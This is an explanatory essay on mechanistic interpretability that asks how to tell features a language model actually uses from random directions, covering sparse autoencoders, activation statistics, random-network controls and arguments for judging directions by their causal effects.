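# Telling Model Features from Random Directions by Their Effects on Computation

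## Directions, features and the residual stream

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In a language model, the intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word) at each layer. Researchers treat each activation as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They often report that a particular direction in that space represents a property of the text, such as its sentiment or the fact that it is in Arabic, and they call such directions features.

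A researcher can propose any direction in the residual stream as a feature, and there are infinitely many. Only some of these directions affect what the model does next. They are hard to identify because a direction can describe the activations well and still play no part in the computation.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first looks up a vector for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers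 so far. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

A layer reads from the stream by rescaling it and multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, and writes to it by adding a vector. That vector stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream's width, d, is the same at every layer: 768 in GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019), 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B, and tens of thousands in large models. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. From this ratio, Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 neurons per stream dimension and the later layers another 100, all communicating through the same vector.

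In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every weight matrix to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Trained models depart from this somewhat, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes the departure to Adam, a common training algorithm. Still, the theory explains why researchers can't expect each of the 768 coordinates to match a concept and have to find the interesting directions first.

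A direction is a vector v of length 1, and an activation x has a value along it, the dot product

x · v = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x_d v_d = ‖x‖ cos θ

where ‖x‖ is the length of the activation and θ the angle between the two. If x is (3, 4), its value along (0.6, 0.8) is 5, and along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) it is 0. A neuron in the next MLP layer does much the same sum. It takes the dot product of the stream with its own weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

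### Concepts as directions, in superposition

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store concepts as directions. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out, each feature i has its own vector aᵢ, and an activation is a weighted sum of these vectors:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text. The strength may depend on the text in a complicated way, and only the step from strengths to activation is linear. One argument for expecting this is that a later neuron can detect a linearly stored feature in a single step, whereas other codes generally need more layers to decode.

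Evidence for the linear representation hypothesis goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts for which researchers have since found directions they can read and manipulate. This is good evidence that many concepts have directions, but much weaker evidence that everything a model computes takes that form. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in what they count as the same representation.

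The word "feature" also lacks a firm definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in the toy-model paper. "Any function of the input" seemed too broad because it would include cat-plus-car, which looks like a mixture of two plausible features, cat and car. "A property humans understand" seemed too narrow because a model might rely on something people have not yet noticed. They tentatively settled on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. None of the three definitions mentions what later layers do with the direction, so it helps to separate two senses of "feature", both of which can apply to the same direction. A feature of the activations is a direction that helps describe how activations are distributed. A feature of the model is a direction or variable that the model's later computation uses.

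A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that writes about everything presumably needs more than 768 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. The cost is interference, since an active feature slightly shifts the readings along other features' directions. In the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to squeeze five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU:

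- With features that were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three.
- With each feature absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs.
- At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

When five feature directions form a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72° apart, so a reading along one feature's direction picks up about 0.31 of its neighbour's strength. This interference would be severe if all five features were usually active together, but it is tolerable when two are rarely active at once. According to the paper, it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

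Storing a feature and reading it are also separate matters. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give each feature a representation vector aᵢ, which the activation contains, and a probe vector bᵢ, which recovers the strength by a dot product:

bᵢ · x = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum over all other features j of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ)

The reading is accurate when bᵢ · aᵢ is close to 1 and the sum of the remaining terms is small. So bᵢ must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but those vectors need not be perpendicular to one another, and aᵢ and bᵢ can point in quite different directions. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough for linear reading, and not many fewer will do. A decoder that can use any method needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. In both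 cases, for a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width.

For the linear case, they choose the vectors at random, because random vectors in a space with enough dimensions are close to perpendicular. If a model's features were arranged this way, a single feature direction, taken by itself, would look exactly like a random one.

### How random directions behave

Take two unit vectors in d dimensions, the second drawn uniformly from all directions (an isotropic random direction). Rotate the space so that the first lies along the first coordinate axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then just the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore averages zero, with a typical size of

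1/√d

The typical size of the cosine is about 0.036 for GPT-2 small and about 0.021 for Gemma-2-2B, so a typical random pair is within one or two degrees of a right angle. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) does the same derivation for 384 dimensions and gets 0.051. Simulation agrees with the formula. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) sampled random pairs in about 8,000 dimensions and found 99.9% of the cosines within 0.036 of zero, which is a little over three times the typical size for that many dimensions.

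An activation of length 100 in GPT-2 small will have a value of around 3.6, positive or negative, along a random direction, so a non-zero value alone isn't evidence that the direction is a feature. Similarly, adding a random vector of length 100 to an activation shifts its value along any given feature's direction by around 3.6, so a random change slightly affects nearly all of the model's features.

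Researchers often judge whether two directions are related by comparing their cosine with 1/√d, the typical size for random directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared directions derived from prompts with different cues in Gemma-3 12B and found cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 among three of them, against a typical random value below 0.02, so those three are clearly related. But this test assumes vectors spread evenly over all directions, and a model's own vectors do not. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) measured the cosine between every pair of token embeddings in GPT-2 small and found an average of 0.27, more than seven times the typical random value. Even two unrelated words in that model can therefore have a cosine that would be very unlikely for two random vectors. The choice of random direction for a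 comparison thus matters a good deal.

### Where candidate directions come from

The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is to contrast two groups of prompts. A researcher collects prompts that show the concept and prompts that do not, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the mean of the second group from the mean of the first. Ideally, this cancels everything except the concept, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that other factors that accompany the concept in a finite set of prompts can contaminate the result. If the polite prompts are also longer, the "politeness" direction will be partly a length direction. To check the result, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes the difference for each matched pair of examples and takes its cosine with the overall vector. A low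 average cosine means that the overall vector represents most of the pairs poorly. A related method is the linear probe, a classifier that learns weights on the activations to predict a label, and these weights also define a direction.

Principal component analysis needs no labels. The first principal component is the direction along which recorded activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. There are at most d components, too few to give each feature its own direction if the model has more features than dimensions.

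Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant for that case. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent (many papers call it a feature). Latent i has an encoder vector wᵢ and a constant cᵢ, which set its value, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it writes:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

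Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b a constant vector and F the size of the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, averaged over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (the sum over i of fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises active latents, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the first. L0 is the average number of latents with a non-zero value on a token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of this design on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. Their largest had about 34 million latents, and L0 was below 300, so fewer than one latent in a hundred thousand was active on a typical token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active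 in a sample of ten million tokens.

The training objective contains only x and x̂, with no term for what the language model does with the activation afterwards. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier study of a one-layer model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) noted this and considered it an advantage, because downstream effects could then serve as a separate check on the latents.

### Changing an activation and measuring the result

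To observe downstream effects, a researcher stops the model partway, alters the residual stream, and lets the remaining layers run on the altered vector. Ablation removes a direction's contribution or replaces it with a fixed or resampled value. Perturbation moves the activation along the direction by a chosen distance or angle. Patching copies a value from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, for instance from a sentence about Paris into a sentence about Rome, to test whether the output changes to match.

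The usual measure of the outcome is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the next-token probabilities before and after. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) the probability after the intervention, then

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all tokens t of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

The divergence is zero when the intervention changes nothing, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. If the model was evenly split between two tokens and the intervention makes the split 90–10, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Because it covers the whole vocabulary, it registers an effect even when nobody knew in advance which tokens to watch, but it doesn't show what kind of change took place.

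### Does the model use the direction?

Every method for finding directions in activations returns some, whether or not the model uses them. Subtracting the mean activations of two arbitrary sets of prompts gives a vector, a probe trained on meaningless labels still learns weights, and an SAE fills its dictionary with whatever lowers its loss. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and did not take a side. They also worried that a sufficiently powerful dictionary-learning algorithm might recover features that are present in the activations but that the model itself cannot access or use.

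Researchers use two kinds of evidence to tell features from random directions, activation statistics and functional effects. Activation statistics come from recorded activations alone, and include how much the activations vary along the direction, how often a latent is active, and which texts give it its highest values. Functional effects are changes in later layers or in the output when somebody alters the activation along the direction. Templeton and colleagues tried to establish a claim of each kind for the latents they examined closely, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The first was that the concept is reliably present in the text when the latent is active (specificity), and the second was that changing the latent's value changes the model's behaviour to match. To score specificity, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the latent's description fitted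 the text on which it was active, which requires only the text and the latent's values. Testing the second claim requires intervening on the model.

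## What activation statistics show, and where they mislead

Activation statistics are the easiest evidence to collect. A researcher runs the model over a body of text once, saves the activations at one layer, and can then examine any number of directions. Most of the statistics rest on the idea that properties of text are sparse. Most sentences are not in Arabic and do not mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so the values along a real feature's direction should be distributed differently from those along a random direction. The difficulty is that text is already sparse in this way before the model processes it.

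### Variance, sparsity and kurtosis

The variance along a direction is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. Variance is high along directions that the layers write to strongly, while the average over random directions is 1/d of the total variance, where d is the number of dimensions. However, a rare feature has lower variance than a common one of the same strength. A feature that switches between 0 and 1 has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. The variance is 0.25 for a feature active on half of all tokens and 0.0099 for one active on 1% of them, so the rare feature would have to be about five times as strong to have the same variance.

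Sparsity is the fraction of tokens on which the value is zero or close to it. Along a raw direction, interference from other features makes nearly every value slightly non-zero, so the researcher has to choose a threshold for what counts as zero. SAE latents can be exactly zero, but their sparsity is weak evidence that they are model features, because training enforces it. One common design, the TopK SAE, keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so its latents are sparse even when the input is pure noise.

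Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and it needs no threshold. For values y with mean μ,

excess kurtosis = (average of (y − μ)⁴) / (average of (y − μ)²)² − 3

Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so that a Gaussian has a value of zero. A direction whose value is usually near zero and occasionally large has high excess kurtosis.

A feature that is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0099. The average fourth power of its deviation from the mean is 0.01 × 0.99⁴ + 0.99 × 0.01⁴, or about 0.0096. Dividing this by the squared variance, 0.0099², gives about 98, and subtracting 3 leaves an excess kurtosis of about 95.

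Adding up 1,000 independent features of this kind with equal weights multiplies both the variance and the fourth cumulant (the average fourth power minus three times the squared variance) by 1,000. Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, so it falls by a factor of 1,000, to about 0.095. A random direction gives a similar sum, because it has a small positive or negative cosine with every feature's vector. Those cosines are unequal, which raises the excess kurtosis to roughly 0.29, but a histogram would still look like a bell curve. Independent component analysis, a method much older than SAEs, can exploit this difference between single features and sums by searching for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian.

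The contrast is weaker in superposition because a reading along a feature's direction also contains interference from other features. With 1,000 of these features pointing in random directions in 768 dimensions, the excess kurtosis along one feature's direction is about 18. With 10,000 features, it is about 0.5, compared with 0.03 for a random direction. Features can therefore be hard to detect with this statistic in a model that stores very many of them.

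Kurtosis can also be high for reasons unrelated to features. Suppose activations point evenly in all directions, but 1% of them are ten times as long as the rest. Then the excess kurtosis is over 70 along every direction. Language models often have a few extremely long activations, typically on the first token, so it is wise to exclude those tokens or rescale the activations before measuring.

### Explained variance and probe accuracy

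Explained variance applies to a whole dictionary of directions. It compares the SAE's errors with the spread of the activations around their mean x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

High explained variance means that a dictionary's directions can together rebuild the activations closely. But in a d-dimensional activation space, any d perpendicular directions, even random ones, can rebuild every activation perfectly if all of them may be active at once. Explained variance is therefore only informative alongside L0, the number of directions active at once.

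Even a sparse dictionary with good reconstruction can consist mostly of wrong directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Such a failure would be hard to notice in a real language model, where the true features are unknown. The paper also found that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values remain competitive with fully trained ones.

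Probe accuracy is the fraction of examples that a linear probe labels correctly. If accuracy is high on text unseen in training, the activations contain the information in a form that a single dot product can extract, so a later neuron could in principle use it too. High accuracy on the training text alone is not enough, because a linear probe can separate any d + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels, where d is the dimension of the activations. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so a probe can fit 769 such examples perfectly even if their labels are random.

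A probe's high accuracy on unseen text doesn't show where its information came from. A probe for animal names, for example, can do well just by identifying the current token. The token's identity is in the residual stream from the start, so the probe would work before the first layer runs, and probably also in an untrained network.

### Top-activating examples

The most common way to interpret a direction is to list the passages with the highest values along it and look for a shared theme. Calling a direction a bridge feature because its top twenty passages are all about bridges assumes that a random direction would not also produce a list with a theme.

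Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested that assumption on image networks in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). Researchers at the time often explained a neuron by showing the images that activated it most. Szegedy and colleagues compared these sets of images with sets for random directions in the same layer, choosing the images whose activations had the largest dot product with a random vector. For both handwritten digits and photographs, the sets for random directions looked about as coherent as those for neurons. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

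They judged the sets by eye. Random directions did worse in later work that used a numerical score. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted how many labelled visual concepts the neurons of an image network matched. When they applied random rotations to the layer, the number of distinct concepts fell substantially. So the neurons were in some way special, even though looking at top images had not shown it.

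Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a related problem in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they picked out the sentences that most activated a given neuron in each of several datasets. The sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but those from another often had a different and equally obvious one. The same was true of directions that combine many neurons, including random directions.

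Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations, in which similar sentences lie close together. Nearby points have similar values along any direction, so they rank close to one another in the list. The cluster furthest out along the direction can then supply all the top examples, which share a theme because the sentences in a cluster are similar. A different dataset fills a different part of the space and has a different outermost cluster, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets. Sampling passages from the whole range of values also helps, since a theme that fits the top twenty may not fit any that rank lower.

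### Automated interpretability scores

SAEs have too many latents for people to read examples for each. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this kind of reading for neurons in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. One language model reads passages marked with a neuron's values and writes a short explanation. A second model sees only the explanation and passages, and predicts the neuron's value on every token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Researchers call this simulation scoring and use it for SAE latents as well as neurons.

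Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no questions instead. In detection scoring, the judging model uses the explanation to identify which of several passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judging model identifies the passages in which the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent was active.

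A common summary of such answers is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two further tests that are harder to pass with a vague description. In the contrastive test, Claude writes two sentences that are as alike as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. The researchers find latents that are active on just one of the two. Claude then sees a latent's top examples and has to say which sentence activated it. The researchers devised this test after repeated disappointments with latents. For example, a "flower" latent might be active on a description of one kind of flower but not another. In the sort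 test, Claude sees the top examples of two latents and one extra passage, and has to assign the passage to the right latent. This checks whether latents with similar meanings can be distinguished.

Anthropic described the tests as preliminary and interpretability as a "nebulous concept". Earlier experiments had given them a strong prior that SAEs with a lower loss have better latents, so they selected scores that improved as the loss fell. The selected scores could distinguish newer SAE designs from the original one, but not reliably from each other. This is a sensible way to choose an SAE design, but it provides no evidence about whether the model uses the latents, because the loss is itself computed from activations alone.

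### The same scores on untrained networks

If high scores came from what a model has learned, SAEs trained on an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 under the title *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes of 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

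- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomised, embeddings kept:** Gaussian noise replaces the weights, with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix, except in the token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up first) and the final matrix that produces the predictions.
- **Fully re-randomised:** the same, with those two matrices randomised as well.
- **Step 0:** the model's actual starting weights, before any training.
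- **Control:** the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurs, so that no word has a consistent vector.

For every version, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream using 100 million tokens of text, with one SAE at every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, with 32 latents active on each token. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to write the explanations and do the judging.

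The fuzzing curves for the trained and random models were far closer to each other than to the control, and so were the detection scores. For the largest model, Heap and colleagues also report a fuzzing score and a measure called token entropy for each of 16 latents per version, two at each of eight layers. The averages over these latents are as follows.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
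|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully re-randomised | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

With so few latents, a gap of 0.02 between scores isn't meaningful, but the trained model's scores fall noticeably in its later layers. Its four latents at layers 24 and 28 average 0.71, while those of the three random versions average between 0.87 and 0.94. On this small sample, someone who used the score to decide which network had learned something would mistakenly pick a random one.

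Token entropy does separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues took each latent's top examples and added up how much of its total activation fell on each token in the vocabulary. The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, which means that most latents in the random models were active on one token or a handful of them. A latent at layer 24 of the fully re-randomised model was active on the word "vegetables", and one at layer 28 of the model with its original embeddings was active on the ampersand and got a perfect score of 1. In the trained model, by comparison, one latent at layer 16 was active on numbers in street addresses and scored 0.96 with an entropy of 0.41.

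A latent that is active on one token is the easiest kind to explain, and even a wrong explanation sometimes scores well. One latent at layer 16 of the fully re-randomised model was active on the letters "cou", in words like "couple" and the French "parcourez". Its explanation, "Polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.95. Presumably the same letters were marked so often that the judge hardly needed the explanation.

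The usual measures of SAE quality did not distinguish the models much better. Explained variance and the cosine between activation and reconstruction were broadly similar in trained and random models, and often far lower in the control. The total size of the latents' values did distinguish the step-0 models, especially at larger sizes. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because the scale of the weights changes during training. The re-randomised models, which match the trained scale, were closer to the trained models, so the result of such a comparison seems to depend partly on how the network is randomised.

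They also computed a functional measure, the cross-entropy loss score. It measures how much the model's predictions worsen when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, relative to how much they worsen when zeros replace it. The trained models' scores were in line with those of other published SAEs. The measure is meaningless for random models, because their predictions are very bad whichever activation they receive.

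The main result doesn't seem to depend on one choice of settings. It held for SAEs trained on a billion tokens in two of the models, and for various dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents in the 160-million-parameter model. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a very crude SAE, with twice as many latents as dimensions and only four active at a time, was clearly worse than the standard SAEs on explained variance and on the loss score, but its automated interpretability scores were similar to theirs.

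The paper's claim is narrower than its original title suggests. Heap and colleagues write in the published abstract that the scores are similar "in many settings", and that high average scores do not by themselves guarantee that an SAE has found something the model learned. SAEs on trained models may still find such things. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens (high entropy) and whose activity the explanations still predicted (high scores). Averages over all latents hid this difference. Heap and colleagues also warn that token entropy is only an indirect measure of how abstract a latent is.

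### Why a random network looks interpretable

A random network still receives real text. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and even in the fully re-randomised version each token has its own vector, which stays the same every time the token occurs. With thousands of dimensions, these vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. The embeddings therefore already form a superposition code in which exactly one of about 50,000 features is active at each position. The random layers add to the residual stream without removing the token's vector, so an SAE many layers later can still find it. In the control, a token's vector is no longer the same at each occurrence, and the scores drop to the level of guessing.

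Multiplying by random weights does not destroy the structure either. If an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a little noise, x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the feature vectors and z their strengths, then after multiplication by a weight matrix W it is

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

Multiplying x by W changes the vectors but not their strengths z, so z is just as sparse. An SAE trained on Wx can recover the columns of WD as features, even though W was randomly generated.

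Heap and colleagues also considered whether random networks add sparse-looking structure. They generated toy data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, along with Gaussian data of the same mean and spread, and passed both through a random two-layer network with a ReLU. Before the data passed through the network, SAEs could describe the toy data far more sparsely than the Gaussian data at the same explained variance. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, because the network's output looked fairly sparse for both inputs. Real word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations but did not determine which matters more in transformers.

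### Activations as a place to start

Some specialists found the result less surprising. Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a randomised copy of their one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token features, and others active on odd mixes of contexts that they could not sensibly interpret. They took this as evidence that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would give. According to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks considered the findings of Heap and colleagues valid but partly a product of the scoring pipeline. That seems right, because single-token latents are much easier to score. It suggests comparing trained and random models on latents of similar complexity, or at least reporting the entropy next to the score.

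There are also practical reasons to begin with activations. Whatever later layers read from the residual stream must be present in it, so searching the activations is a reasonable way to find candidates. It also takes far less compute than intervening on every latent. An SAE of the size that Heap and colleagues used on the 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 262,000 latents, and testing each one separately would take 262,000 partial runs of the model for a single prompt. Statistics can narrow the latents to a list worth testing, particularly if the researcher discards whatever an untrained network would also have produced. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine control.

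Researchers still disagree about how well activations alone can identify a model's features. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods relying only on activations are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. A commenter on the post replied that it should be possible in principle to notice some of the relevant structure, such as a space that splits into independent parts, without looking at later layers. The response was that activations can contain structure that the model doesn't use. But both sides agreed that the post gave no conclusive argument against starting from activations.

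## The argument for judging a direction by its effects

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research argue that any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, which may not be features of the model. Their main example is SAEs, but they also apply the argument to principal component analysis and the study of individual neurons.

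They suggest a rough way to define the two terms precisely. The features of the activations are the directions that let the recorded activations be described in the fewest bits. The features of the model are the directions that make a causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature influences a later one. These two criteria need not give the same directions.

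### A coordinate that nothing reads

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates. The first, x₁, has a variance of 4, and the second, x₂, has a variance of 0.25. The rest of the network computes

y = 0 · x₁ + 4 · x₂

The variance of y is the sum of each squared weight times the variance of its coordinate, which gives 0² × 4 + 4² × 0.25 = 4. All of this comes from x₂, yet x₁ has sixteen times the variance of x₂. Principal component analysis would therefore list x₁ first, and someone who kept only x₁ would explain 94% of the variance in the activations but none of the variance in the output. Ablation ranks the two coordinates correctly, because fixing x₁ at its mean leaves y unchanged, while fixing x₂ at its mean makes y constant.

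Collecting more activations wouldn't help, because the same recorded values of x₁ and x₂ are compatible with any pair of weights. A real model is unlikely to give a high-variance direction a weight of exactly 0, but the ranking would still be wrong if the weight were 0.5.

A direction matters in practice when inputs move the activation along it and this changes what later layers compute. A large weight alone is therefore also not enough. A third coordinate that never varied would add nothing to the variance of y, even with a weight of 100. In 2024, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic similarly suggested that a feature is both a representation of something in the input and an action on the output. They expected both to be sparse, so that few features are active on a given input and few have much influence on a given output. An ordinary SAE enforces only the sparsity of the representation, and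 they proposed adding a penalty on effects to its training.

### The four problems

The Apollo researchers describe four ways a decomposition of activations can go wrong. Most of their examples are imaginary toy models, so they show that these failures are possible but not how common they are.

Activations can contain structure from the data that the model doesn't use. Imagine a model that receives two numbers and computes something from them. In the training data, the pairs of numbers all fall on a complicated curve, but the model doesn't use this relationship. The activations still trace out the curve, perhaps in distorted form, because they are functions of the input. An SAE could then use dictionary entries to represent segments of a curve that plays no part in the computation. Text has far more regularities than a finite model can learn to use, so the researchers expect a language model's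 activations to contain many such unused relationships.

Looking at several layers doesn't automatically remove them. As a commenter on the post noted, if the next layer only rotated the space, the curve would remain, and a method that decomposes both layers together would still find it. By the same reasoning, a change in the output is better evidence that the model uses a direction than a change in the next layer's activations. The latter is weak evidence, especially in the residual stream, which carries any change forward by default.

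Even when the model uses a structure, an SAE may divide it up differently than the model does. Suppose the activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents might assign each latent a short segment of the curve, while the model uses only 100 directions, spaced coarsely along most of the curve and finely where its task requires precision. The SAE's latents would then have little in common with the model's directions. In GPT-2 small, SAEs trained on the residual stream before the first layer similarly find a set of latents that divides up the curve encoding each token's position.

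In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his annotations to a song he wrote about interpretability, Christopher Potts of Stanford makes the related point that an SAE's latents are not uniquely determined, even with perfect reconstruction and a fixed level of sparsity. For example, the usual penalty on the total size of the latents' values is the same whether one latent represents a concept or several latents share it.

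The best-known of the four problems is composition. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two active for each object. It could also learn one latent for each of the four combinations, with one active for each object. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the combinations. If the vectors for "red" and "square" are perpendicular and of length 1, their sum has length √2, so the penalty for a red square is about 1.41 with a "red square" latent and 2 with separate latents. The SAE therefore learns "red square", although no later layer uses that combination as such.

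SAEs don't always learn combinations of features. If k features are active at once in each of two groups, a dictionary with a latent for each pair needs k² active latents, and one with a latent for each feature needs 2k. The pairs are sparser when k is 1, but when k is 3 they need nine active latents instead of six. In reply to a comment, the Apollo researchers accepted that SAEs sometimes find the separate features. They object that sparsity determines which features the SAE learns in either case, and the model's computation might use different ones.

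The last problem is that computing a function produces by-products. The researchers imagine an MLP layer that approximates x² with ten ReLU neurons. Later layers receive only one weighted sum of the ten neurons, so the nine perpendicular directions in neuron space have no effect on them.

A smaller version with three neurons makes the difficulty visible. For x = 0, 1, 2 and 3,

x² = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

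The output reads the neurons along the direction (1, 2, 2)/3. If the four inputs are equally common, the first principal component of the neurons' activations explains 95% of the variance but is about 36° away from that direction. Nobody could correct this error from the activations alone. The error would be much harder to spot in the researchers' more realistic case, a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions in superposition, using ten neurons for each.

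This problem seems less serious in the residual stream than among an MLP's neurons. The MLP writes only weighted sums of its neurons to the stream, so the unused combinations never get there. By-products could still appear in the stream when a computation takes several layers and leaves intermediate results there.

### Reading a concept and changing it

If the model does use a concept, it would be natural to expect that the direction that detects it best is also the best direction for changing it. This holds when features are orthogonal, but not in general. Take two features in a plane, with representation vectors a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), about 53° apart. An activation is

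x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + 0.6z₂, 0.8z₂)

Suppose z₁ is how true a statement is and z₂ is something unrelated, such as its length. The dot product of x with a₁ is z₁ + 0.6z₂, which mixes truth with length. Reading truth alone requires a direction perpendicular to a₂, such as (0.8, −0.6), which is about 37° from a₁. Its dot product with x is 0.8z₁, which doesn't depend on z₂.

However, changing z₁ alone requires adding a multiple of a₁. Adding the reading direction instead raises z₁ by 1.25 and lowers z₂ by 0.75, so in terms of these two variables, an attempt to make a statement more true would also make it shorter.

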